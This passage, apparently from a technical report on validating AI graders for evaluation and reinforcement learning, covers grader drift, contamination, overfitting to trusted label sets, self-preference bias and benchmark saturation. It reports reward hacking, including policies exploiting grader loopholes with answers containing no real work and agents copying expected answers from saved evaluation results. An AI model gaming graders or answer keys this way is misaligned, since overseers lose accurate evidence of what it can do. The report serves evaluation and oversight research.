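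If the error rate rises to 20%, the total will typically reach 20 dollars after about 25 labels. In practice, a developer would adjust the size of the bets as evidence came in. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of guarantee with PPI, so that automated labels can supplement a few true ones.

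Li used a betting method to detect changes in the grader itself, which can happen when a company updates a model without notice. The method repeatedly rescored the same 200 human-labeled items. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a slightly more lenient grader, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. It raised a false alarm in only 3% of runs with no change.

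A developer can't use fixed items to detect that a policy has learned to exploit an unchanged grader, so they still need fresh samples from the current policy.

### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

Fresh samples reveal an exploit only after the policy has begun using it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict exploitation before training. They started with 14 known types of answer to mathematics problems that contained no real work. For each type, they measured how often the grader accepted it and how often the policy produced it, and they called the product of the two rates the exposure.

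Training can reinforce an answer only if the policy writes it and the grader accepts it, so both rates matter. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per training step. If the grader accepts one trick 90% of the time, but the policy uses it only once in 10,000 answers, the trick is rewarded about once every 43 steps. If the grader accepts another trick only 20% of the time, but it appears in 5% of answers, it is rewarded two or three times per step. The policy is likely to exploit the second trick first, although the grader is much better at rejecting it.

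Lyu and colleagues ran 36 main training runs with seven graders, and the policy exploited the grader in 12 of them. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six of them. In the 24 runs with the four main graders, they measured how well exposure and false-positive rate each separated exploited tricks from unexploited ones.

| Score | AUROC |
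|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 |
| Grader's false-positive rate on the trick | 0.937 |
| How often the policy produces the trick | 0.847 |
| Grader's accuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 |

Graders' accuracy on ordinary answers did not help predict whether they would be exploited. The AUROC was below 0.5, meaning that the more accurate graders were, if anything, exploited more, but with only four graders this could easily be chance. One grader with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with a balanced accuracy of 0.933, was exploited in only one. Anyone choosing between these two by their accuracy on a trusted set of ordinary answers would have picked the one that was exploited more often.

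Most of the improvement over ordinary accuracy came from testing the grader on the tricks at all, since the false-positive rate alone reached 0.937. How often the policy produced each trick mattered more when the two rates disagreed. Lyu and colleagues did six additional runs with pairs of tricks for which exposure disagreed with one of the two rates, and exposure correctly predicted which trick the policy would exploit first in all six.

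The experiment made exploitation much more likely than normal. The policy was a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and only 19 of its 174,760 original answers used any of the tricks. Lyu and colleagues therefore added tricks to its fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning, replacing about a quarter of the examples in most of the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the six additional runs. Three control runs without added tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The results explain which available trick a policy will exploit first, but not how often ordinary policies discover tricks on their own.

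All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. When a policy can rarely solve a problem, a trick that the grader accepts may be the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so the algorithm reinforces it strongly. An accepted trick had about 2.6 times as much influence on training on hard problems as on easy ones. Developers who label fresh samples should therefore include enough hard prompts.

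Fixing the grader's most exposed fault may not be enough. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick that the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different one instead, with a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. The method also needs a list of tricks to test, and a larger policy may find some that nobody has listed. Developers can extend the list by having experts read highly rewarded answers during training, then testing how often the grader accepts each new trick they find.

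## How trusted sets leak into training and grader development

All of these checks assume that the trusted set has not influenced the grader or the policy. That assumption can fail in four ways. Questions or gold labels can end up in a model's training data. Developers can tune a grader's prompt on the same labels they later use to certify it. They can score many policies on the same questions and keep the one that scores highest. Models can also help write the gold labels, in which case the check partly compares one model with another.

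### Test questions in training data

The usual way to look for leaked questions is to write new ones of the same kind and see whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a public set of math problems. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. Other people, shown one new problem among four old ones, picked it out 22% of the time, barely better than guessing. Some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models more likely to reproduce GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops. The frontier models of the time showed little or no drop.

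OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a more recent case involving SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that engineers had checked by hand. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact task description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its ID. OpenAI did not estimate how many points this memorization adds to a score.

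The leak also helped models pass flawed tests. Engineers audited 138 problems that o3, an older model, had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole set. One problem's tests required a function with a specific name that the task description never mentioned. A model that had memorized the original fix could supply the name, while a correct solution that used a different name would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

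A policy can also find the answers without having trained on them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes contract-reviewing agents that found saved results from earlier evaluations, copied the expected answers and passed all 47 cases. Without access to files, the same system passed 68.1%. The copying was exposed by a mistake in the answer key, which required the agent in one case to flag an ordinary period as a serious violation, something no honest review would do.

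These leaks involved questions for testing policies, but expert verdicts for testing graders can leak the same way, and some, such as the physicians' verdicts in HealthBench, are public. Suppose the running example's grader had memorized the gold labels for a third of the 200 answers. It would disagree with the experts on about 24 answers instead of 36, and its pass rate would look 4 points too high instead of 6. PPI would then subtract only 4 points from the score on new answers, even though the grader still inflates that score by 6.

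The GSM1k approach would probably miss this. The grader would agree with the experts on 88% of the old answers and 82% of the new ones, but with 100 new labels, that six-point difference would have a margin of error of about nine points.

### Tuning a grader on the labels that certify it

Suppose a developer writes 50 versions of a grader's prompt, each of which would agree with experts on 82% of answers in the long run. The developer tests all 50 on the same 100 gold labels and keeps the version with the highest score. In a simulation that draws 100 random verdicts for each version, each with an 82% chance of matching the expert, the highest of the 50 scores averages 90 over many repetitions. The chosen prompt therefore looks eight points better than it is, on average. Any one version has only a 2% chance of scoring 90 or more, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is 64%.

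The table shows the average overstatement in percentage points.

| Versions tried | 100 labels | 400 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| 200 | 9.7 | 5.1 |

Real prompts for the same model make many of the same mistakes, which reduces how much choosing the best one inflates its score. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of 0.5, choosing the best of 50 on 100 labels inflates the winner's score by about six points, and at 0.8 by about four. Choosing the top scorer is still worthwhile when some versions really are better, but its score will usually be too high.

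Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tuned a prompt for DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview on 540 texts they had scored themselves, then tested it on 108 others. DeepSeek's weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily, fell from 0.555 to 0.350. Four other graders used the same prompt but had played no part in tuning it. Their kappas changed by at most 0.05, so the new texts were not simply harder to score. Some of DeepSeek's drop may still be chance, since its exact matches fell only from 54.8% to 48.1%.

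The study tested whether models describe false facts less faithfully than true ones, and its main result depended on the choice of grader. The difference was 0.177 on a five-point scale with DeepSeek as the grader and 0.049 with Kimi K3, which agreed better with the human scores.

Wahi reports a larger drop. A code-quality grader matched the reference label for 80% of a small tuning set, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54 code directories. Over six rounds of prompt changes, agreement on the full set was 46%, 44%, 46%, 44%, 43% and 52%. Wahi credits the final gain to making the grader write its reasons before its score.

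But the best round was only six points above the average of all six. If the six prompts were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best would beat the average by about that much by chance. The grader's average error also fell in that round, so the change may have helped, but only fresh labels could confirm it.

### Scoring many policies on the same questions

The same thing happens when a developer compares policies on a fixed set of questions with reference answers. If 50 policies are all truly 60% accurate and make independent mistakes, the highest score on 100 questions will be about 71%.

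Repeated scoring can do much more damage when each new attempt uses earlier scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 200 sheets of random guesses. The best sheet will score about 64%. The attacker can do better by keeping every sheet that scored at least 50% and answering each question with the majority vote of those sheets. Each kept sheet is right slightly more often than chance on these questions, and voting combines these small advantages into a score of about 78%. On new questions, the same method would still score 50%. Developers who adjust a policy after every score may do a milder version of this unintentionally.

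Blum and Hardt's remedy, also called the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so most random sheets reveal almost nothing. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, an ordinary leaderboard gave badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance.

With the Ladder, developers don't learn how most of their attempts did, and small real improvements go unreported. The Ladder also can't remove the luck involved in picking the best of many attempts. Blum and Hardt prove that for any method, the worst-case error is at least proportional to √(log *k*/*n*) for *k* submissions and *n* labels, even if nobody adapts to the scores.

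The guarantee for the Ladder itself is useless for small sets, because with 50 submissions and 100 labels it allows the reported score to be off by about 70 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that the number of labels needed to guarantee a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant uses. Several teams in one company would cause the same problem if they queried the same set separately and shared what they learned.

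Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, developed a reusable holdout. The developer has a tuning set to examine freely and a holdout set that only a program can read. For each grader or policy the developer wants to test, the program does the following:

1. It compares the average result on the tuning set with the average on the holdout set.
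2. If the two are close, it returns the tuning-set figure, so the developer learns only that they are close.
3. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

With enough labels, every answer from a reusable holdout is very likely to be within a chosen distance of the truth, even if each question depends on all the earlier answers. The developer can ask a huge number of questions as long as few of them draw on the budget. In one experiment, the labels were random, so nothing could predict them better than 50% of the time. An analyst used an ordinary holdout set of 10,000 examples both to choose 500 variables and to test the result, and measured an accuracy of over 63%, an error that the reusable holdout prevented.

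But the proof requires far more labels than experts could supply. For 50 questions, a tolerance of ten points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, it requires over a million labels. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings in the proof aren't meant for direct use, and they used looser ones in the experiment. A developer with 100 labels might still benefit from the method, but would have no guarantee.

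Overfitting from repeated scoring may be mild in practice. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a competition on the website Kaggle. The leading submissions did no better on the 3,600 labels behind the public leaderboard than on the 8,400 private ones. People who only check whether a new attempt clearly beats their best are, in effect, using the Ladder. The competition result is reassuring for large sets, but luck inflates scores about six times as much with 100 labels as with 3,600.

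### Gold labels written by models

Senior engineers scored only 15 of Wahi's 54 code directories. Wahi then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. The paper acknowledges that this gives a model a role that it argues models shouldn't have. Assuming the grader was tuned on the same 15 directories, it matched 12 of the engineers' 15 scores but only 16 of the model's 39 labels. Overfitting could explain that gap, but so could differences between the model's labels and the scores engineers would have given. Having engineers score some of the 39 would help distinguish between these explanations.

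Model-written labels can be accurate on average but unreliable for single items. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the combined judgment of three models as its gold labels and compared these labels with human choices on 100 pairs of answers. The three judges preferred the larger of two Llama models 66% of the time, and people preferred it 63% of the time. But the gold labels matched the human choices on only 74% of the pairs, when chance alone would give about 54%, for a kappa of 0.43.

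Experts may also consult a model while labeling, as some crowd workers already do. Suppose the experts in the running example had accepted the grader's verdict on a random 30% of the answers. Agreement would rise from 82% to 87%, and the measured excess in the pass rate would fall from 6 points to about 4, even though the grader would be no better.

Using a different model to write the labels helps less if that model is related to the grader or the policy. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had the same three models judge the results. Judges usually favored the model trained on their own answers. The bias score averaged 16% to 28% in four of six pairings and was close to zero in the two that paired GPT-4o with Llama. If two trained models are evenly matched, a score of 20% means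 that each wins 60% of comparisons under the judge whose answers it was trained on and 40% under the other judge. The main experiment had no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge was closer to the truth.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measured self-preference using criteria that software can check. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if the code was its own rather than an unrelated model's. These mistakes were rare, since 97% of its verdicts on code were right. They may also not come from favoritism, because a model that misunderstands a problem when writing code may misunderstand it again when grading. On an instruction-following test, only two of the 12 graders favored their own answers by a statistically significant amount. On HealthBench, self-preference changed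 scores by up to 10 points, but this was measured against a vote of five models, not physicians' judgments.

A grader may also prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) accounted for this by comparing how different graders judged the same answers. In 9,312 judgments by four families of older open-weight models, graders gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than graders from other families did. No model judged its own answers, and adjusting for human verdicts on some of the pairs hardly changed the result.

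*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human scores and found no such preference among graders of answers from three models. Because the effect varies so much, a developer who relies on model-written labels should test for it by having people label some of the same answers.

### Keeping the trusted set independent

The simplest protection is to tune on one set of labels and certify on another. With 100 labels in each, the winner of the 50 equally good prompts would score 82% on average on the certification set, with a margin of error of about 7.5 points. Many projects have fewer labels. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes tuning a grader on 20 labeled samples and testing it on 10 others, where a measure of agreement rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Separating the two sets was sound, but ten samples are too few to show that the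 grader had improved.

Wahi's largest test had 100 cases, 19 of them held out. Tuning raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on the other 81 and by 10.5 points, or only two cases, on the 19. Wahi considers this good evidence of real improvement, but rerunning an unchanged test could change the result by one case.

If a grader fails certification and the developer looks at which answers it got wrong, the certification set becomes another tuning set. The developer learns much less from only a "pass" or "fail", and a second method by Dwork and colleagues builds on this. If the developer stops at the first pass, then before each attempt they know only that all the earlier ones failed. They can't use that to tailor a grader to the set, so an ordinary correction for the number of attempts is enough.

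Suppose the developer wants to certify only graders that agree with experts on more than 82% of answers. If a grader has one attempt and must match at least 89 of 100 expert labels, a grader whose true agreement is exactly 82% would wrongly pass about 4% of the time. To keep the same overall risk across ten attempts, the developer would have to raise the pass mark to 92. A grader with a true agreement of 90% would pass the lower mark 70% of the time but the higher one only 32% of the time. A log of every use of the set would give the number of attempts to correct for, but it couldn't show what people remembered or whether they had copied the set.

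Keeping the set private protects it from web crawlers, but anyone testing a commercial model has to send the questions to the company that runs it. The GSM1k researchers therefore held back some spare problems so they could later check for a leak. An evaluator testing a grader can keep the gold labels private and send only the questions and answers.

OpenAI recommends protecting published test data with passwords and canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that let model developers find the data and remove it from training sets. Developers have to search for the string, and they will miss any question that someone has reworded or copied without it. Wahi also plants cases that no system could pass without cheating, like the one about the period, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can expose a policy that copies the answer key, but not a grader that has memorized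 some of the labels or a prompt that fits them too closely.

Another option is to use only items that are newer than the models' training data. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collects new medical cases every week from online forums where verified physicians reply. Of 38 models, 84% did worse on cases from after their training data ended. Leaked older cases could explain this, but so could outdated medical knowledge. Giving the models relevant reference material recovered much of the loss, which suggests that outdated knowledge caused a large part of it.

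New items stay uncontaminated only until the next models train on them, so the developer has to keep paying for new labels. *LiveMedBench* keeps this affordable by having a small model, Qwen3-4B, turn the physicians' replies into grading criteria. Protecting the benchmark from leaked questions has therefore made it depend on gold labels that a model helped to write. Two physicians checked the criteria for 50 of the 2,756 cases.

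## How trusted sets lose their power as models improve

Even a trusted set that never leaks becomes less useful over time. As the policy improves, it gives fewer wrong answers to test the grader on, and the remaining ones are harder to recognize than those in the old set. Medical guidelines and other facts also change, and so do the graders.

### Too few wrong answers

If the running example's policy improves to 95% accuracy, a new random sample of 200 answers will contain only about ten wrong ones, compared with 80 in the original trusted set. If the grader rejects seven of the ten, its true specificity could be anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.89. With a sensitivity of 0.90, J could then be anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.79. Finding 80 wrong answers again would require labeling about 1,600 randomly chosen answers, which would take 320 hours at twelve minutes each.

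Oversampling answers that are likely to be wrong takes fewer expert labels. Suppose a second model flags 1,000 of the policy's 10,000 answers, including 400 of the 500 wrong ones. Experts label 100 flagged answers and 100 unflagged ones, and find 40 wrong answers in the first group and one in the second. With the same 200 labels, the developer now has 41 wrong answers to test the grader on.

To estimate specificity over all the policy's answers, the developer has to weight each answer as described earlier, here by 10 if it was flagged and 90 if it wasn't. If the grader rejects 28 of the 40 flagged wrong answers and accepts the only unflagged wrong answer, its specificity is 280/490, or 57%. An unweighted count would give 28/41, or 68%. If the grader had rejected the unflagged answer too, the weighted estimate would be 76%.

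Because a single answer can matter so much, this design improves precision less than finding 41 wrong answers in a random sample would. If the grader's true specificity is 0.70 in both groups, the design is about as precise as a random sample with 19 wrong answers, which would take about 385 labels. The flags also shouldn't come from the grader being tested, because its rejections include many wrong answers that it caught but none that it missed. Labeling 100 rejected and 100 accepted answers would measure specificity slightly less precisely than labeling a random sample of 200.

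### Mistakes that are harder to recognize

A grader's specificity can fall sharply as policies get stronger. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Jiapeng Li (2026) measured this using 35 coding agents' attempts to fix the same 250 software problems. Automatic tests determined which fixes worked, and three graders saw only the problem and the proposed fix. On the same problems, the graders accepted failed fixes from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failed fixes from the weaker half. The false-positive rate of one grader, GPT-6 Sol, ranged from 2% to 69%, depending on the agent.

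Some of those failed fixes may have been correct. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found many faulty tests. Stronger agents probably write more of the correct fixes that such tests reject.

Reusing the older version's error rates made the scores much less accurate. Across 20 pairs of related agent versions, the raw pass rates misstated the difference between versions by an average of 3.8 points. When Jiapeng Li corrected the newer version's score with the Rogan–Gladen formula and the older version's error rates, the average error rose to 19.5 points. The formula divides by J, which was typically only about 0.25 for one of the graders, Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the correction multiplied any change in that grader's error rates by about four.

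### How tests of graders filled up

Public benchmarks for graders are large trusted sets, and some have quickly lost their usefulness. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders on three of these benchmarks in March and April 2026. The table shows how often four of the graders matched the benchmark labels.

| Grader | Released | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
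|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 88.3% | 66.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 84.3% | 94.4% | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 94.3% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 95.6% | 96.4% |

When *RewardBench* (2024) appeared, the best score on its hard chat questions was 80.6%. By May 2025 the top models scored above 95% overall, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) called the benchmark no longer relevant for the best reward models, partly because of flaws in how it was built. It may have stopped being a good guide even earlier, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

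Harder tests restored the differences between graders for a while. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.6 score the same on RewardBench but 14 points apart on JudgeBench, which uses objectively correct answers as labels. In May 2025, the best reward model scored 64.3% on JudgeBench. A year later, the two best graders in the table differed by about three of its 350 items, and their order reversed when they were ranked by Cohen's kappa. JudgeBench can still separate weaker graders, including GPT-5.4, which scored 81.2%.

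*RM-Bench* (2024) tests whether reward models detect subtle errors when style favors the wrong answer. Most did no better than guessing on its hard items, and by May 2025 the best score on those items was still 56.1%. But a test that separates graders may not identify the best one to train with. *RewardBench 2* (2025), the harder successor to RewardBench, cautions against simply picking its top scorer for reinforcement learning.

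MT-Bench has a different problem. All 21 graders scored between 79% and 85%, probably because its labels are human preferences and people agreed with one another only about 80% of the time. Harder questions wouldn't fix this, because the limit comes from disagreement about the labels.

### Repeated tries and close variants

When single-try scores approach 100%, an evaluator can test for consistency. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept only questions that at least one of five models had gotten wrong in four tries. The final exam has 136 original questions, each with three close variants. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

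The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times in a row, which requires 16 correct answers. The same five models scored 80% to 92% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the family measure.

Much of this increase comes from small error rates adding up over 16 answers. The gap between the two models grew about 4.5-fold, but its margin of error grew about threefold. The stricter measure therefore separated them better, but by much less than the raw gap suggests. The intervals for the top two models still overlapped.

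Repeating a question and varying it reveal different weaknesses. On average, about half of the models' shortfall on whole families of four questions came from questions that a model missed all six times, and half from questions it sometimes got right. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had failures on only one question, so a model that could answer the original often failed on a variant.

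An evaluator could test a grader the same way, by collecting several verdicts on each answer and on slightly altered versions of it. Repetition alone would miss some faults. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts every time, yet both were strongly biased by the order of the two answers being compared.

A set built from failures exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, and it can show improvements that never happened. Suppose a grader judges 200 borderline answers and has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If a developer keeps only the 100 or so it gets wrong, the unchanged grader will get about half of those right on the next run.

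*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports that a small model seemed to improve after one round of training when it was tested on exam questions chosen using the original model's answers. On a freshly drawn exam, the gain was only 0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. A developer can check for the same problem with graders by rerunning the old grader on the selected items before testing a new one.

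### When the grader or the facts change

Replacing a grader can change the scores even if the new one is equally accurate. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) trained open medical models and graded them on HealthBench with Gemma 4 31B instead of the original grader, GPT-4.1. The two graders agree with physicians about equally well, with macro-F1 scores of 0.698 and 0.709. To see how the switch affected scores, the researchers graded answers from gpt-oss-120b, for which OpenAI had published results.

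| Grader | All conversations | Hard conversations | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Gemma gave scores 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did across all conversations and 11.6 points higher on the hard ones, but 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria, a set of 34 general standards. No single constant can make the two graders' scores comparable. Subtracting 6.9 points from all of Gemma's scores would correct the overall score but leave the consensus score 13.3 points below GPT-4.1's.

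GPT-4.1 and Gemma graded different answers from gpt-oss-120b, so the answers could account for some of the difference. But the gaps between Gemma and Qwen3 30B, which graded the same answers, also varied, from 5.9 to 15.8 points.

A developer who changes graders should therefore have the new one regrade the saved answers of every policy in the comparison. This requires no new expert labels. The developer should also save the old grader's verdicts, because the old grader may become unavailable. By the time Kelly and colleagues began their final evaluation, Gemini 3.5 Flash had been retired and requests for it were going to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

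When facts change, some of the gold labels have to change too. Hisada and colleagues note that medical rubrics depend on guidance issued at a particular time, such as Japan's 2025 guidelines on high blood pressure. They suggest maintaining rubrics with the process they used to adapt HealthBench for Japan. A model drafted changes with cited sources, and physicians reviewed them. In that adaptation, specialists had to rewrite only 4.4% of the criteria from scratch. The study did not test whether the process works for keeping a benchmark up to date.

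Changing a rubric also makes old scores less comparable with new ones. When the same answers were graded under the original and adapted rubrics, verdicts changed on 17.7% of the modified criteria. Regrading alone changed 7.3% of verdicts on unchanged criteria.

### Ways to refresh a trusted set

The table compares five ways to keep a 200-item trusted set useful, assuming twelve minutes of expert time per label.

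| Method | New expert time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a quarter of the items with recent outputs | 10 hours each time | Used in public benchmarks |
| Keep some items fixed and rescore them | None | Tested on a real grader change |
| Stop using items that no longer separate graders | None | Proposed for public benchmarks |
| Regrade saved answers after changing graders | None | Shows score offsets on HealthBench |
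| Label two policy versions on the same 80 tasks | 32 hours each time | Tested on recorded agent runs |

Regularly replacing some items keeps the set close to what the policy now produces. LiveBench, a general benchmark for language models, replaces questions monthly, but it tests policies rather than graders. How often to replace items in a set for testing graders is still an open question. New items can also take a lot of work to check. Kelly and colleagues began with 315 question families and discarded 179, because people found the original question too hard or because reviewers found ambiguity, wrong answers or other flaws. Difficult questions need especially careful review. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports dropping 11 of 90 specialist physics questions during labeling, some because they were ill-posed, and also finding the wrong reference answers described earlier.

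Replacing items makes the old and new results hard to compare unless some items stay the same. Suppose the old grader agreed with experts on 92% of the old set, and a new grader agrees with them on 88% of the new set. The drop could come from the grader or from the items. If the sets share 100 items, and the old grader got 92 of those right while the new one gets 95, the new grader is probably no worse and the rest of the new set is probably harder. If the two graders disagree on nine of the shared items, the three-point difference has a margin of error of about six points, so a small overlap can reveal only large changes.

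Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* experiments show how many fixed items it can take to detect a new grader version. With 50 items, and one rescored for every 20 new outputs, the method detected the switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 7% of runs. With 150 items, and one rescored for every eight outputs, it succeeded in 62% of runs on chatbot answers and 38% on summaries. The much better results reported earlier required 200 items and one rescoring for every five outputs. The number of items and the rescoring rate changed together, so it isn't clear from the experiment which mattered more. At the study's prices, rescoring all 200 items once would cost about 30 cents.

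Retirement rules can be automatic. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a benchmark less weight when it stops separating the top models over a recent period. This is probably better than retiring sets by age. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarizes an analysis by Akhtar and colleagues in which 29 of 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, but older benchmarks were not significantly more saturated than newer ones. Items that every good grader gets right may be useless for choosing between graders, but they can still help detect a change in a grader, so a developer should keep some in the fixed overlap.

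Fixed items can't reveal grader mistakes that occur only on a new policy's outputs, so experts still have to label some of those outputs. Jiapeng Li simulated this on expert-labeled records of web agents, comparing two agents on the same 80 tasks. The 95% interval for the difference between the agents was 15.8 points wide on average with expert labels alone and 13.8 points with PPI++. Oversampling tasks on which the grader gave the two agents different verdicts produced an interval of 14.6 points. In the main study of coding agents, the grader narrowed the interval by only 5%, so the comparison took nearly as much expert time as it would have without a grader. However, the developer can reuse the newly labeled outputs as replacement items in the trusted set, so rolling replacement would require no extra labeling.

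## Checking graders on tasks that experts cannot label reliably

Fresh labels help only if experts can tell good outputs from bad ones. That is hard when, for example, a policy writes an AI safety research proposal whose value depends on how future AI systems will behave. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models judge such proposals the way experienced researchers do. For each of 92 pairs of proposals, the grader has to pick the one a researcher preferred. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

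None of the other 18 models did clearly better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5, which came out after Fable 5. The lowest score was about 41%.

### How the researchers arrived at usable labels

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To measure the quality of the labels, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair. The table covers proposals that answered the same question.

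| Preferences counted | Agreement with the other pair | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% | 370 |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 353 |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 76 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 65 |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% | 19 |

Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only when a researcher had also reported strong confidence, a condition that excludes about four-fifths of the comparisons. The benchmark uses only preferences that meet the conditions in the last row. To get enough of them, it also includes pairs that answer different questions. It therefore tests graders on the pairs that researchers found easiest.

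Transcripts of the discussions suggest that more time would settle only some of the disagreements. In 17% of them, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know of relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations about, for example, how well a technique would generalize, and 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently.

### What 92 pairs can show

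A grader that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5 may still have some skill, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer. The score also rose by the same amount when the model scored one proposal at a time, but both tests used the same pairs.

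The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers has a margin of error of about 13 points. That margin assumes the pairs are independent, but they come from only 50 proposals, some of which appear in ten pairs. The gap is probably real, but the set is too small to rank the models, since two graders that disagree on 40% of the pairs would have to score about 13 points apart for the difference to be meaningful.

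The scores below 50% could also be luck, but a bias may have lowered them. Models tended to favor the proposal that better answered the research question, despite instructions not to. According to the post announcing *TASTE*, Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, the model was right on only about four of the other 18 pairs. Hiding the question raised models' accuracy on those 18 by 17 points, which is only three pairs.

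The comparison with people is also uneven. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while the models had no one to discuss it with. In the comments on the post, a team member accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals.

A grader that matches experts 60% of the time is of little use for correcting scores. If the verdicts are evenly split, its squared correlation with the labels is 0.04, so PPI++ would save about 4% of the expert labels, far short of the factor-of-two limit. The labels also record only researchers' preferences, since the study didn't carry out the proposed research.

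### Giving experts more time or an easier question

In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) gave experts far more time. Forty-seven business specialists wrote 413 decision problems based on cases they had worked on. Two of them graded six models' answers to each problem, taking about five hours per problem. Their preference rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.34, which means they put two answers in the same order about 67% of the time. Rankings based on a checklist agreed somewhat better, at 0.43.

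Such labels can still be good enough for comparing models' average scores. Because disagreements over single answers tend to average out, about 100 problems were enough to distinguish each model from the next in the ranking at the 1% significance level. But the labels are a poor basis for deciding whether a grader was right about a particular answer, which matters when its grades are used as rewards.

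Another approach is to ask experts something they can answer. A cardiologist may not know the right diagnosis for a complicated case but may be sure that it isn't heart failure. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgments to estimate a model's accuracy. If a question has *K* options and the expert rules out a randomly chosen wrong one, then

accuracy = 1 − (*K* − 1) × share of questions on which the model chose the ruled-out option

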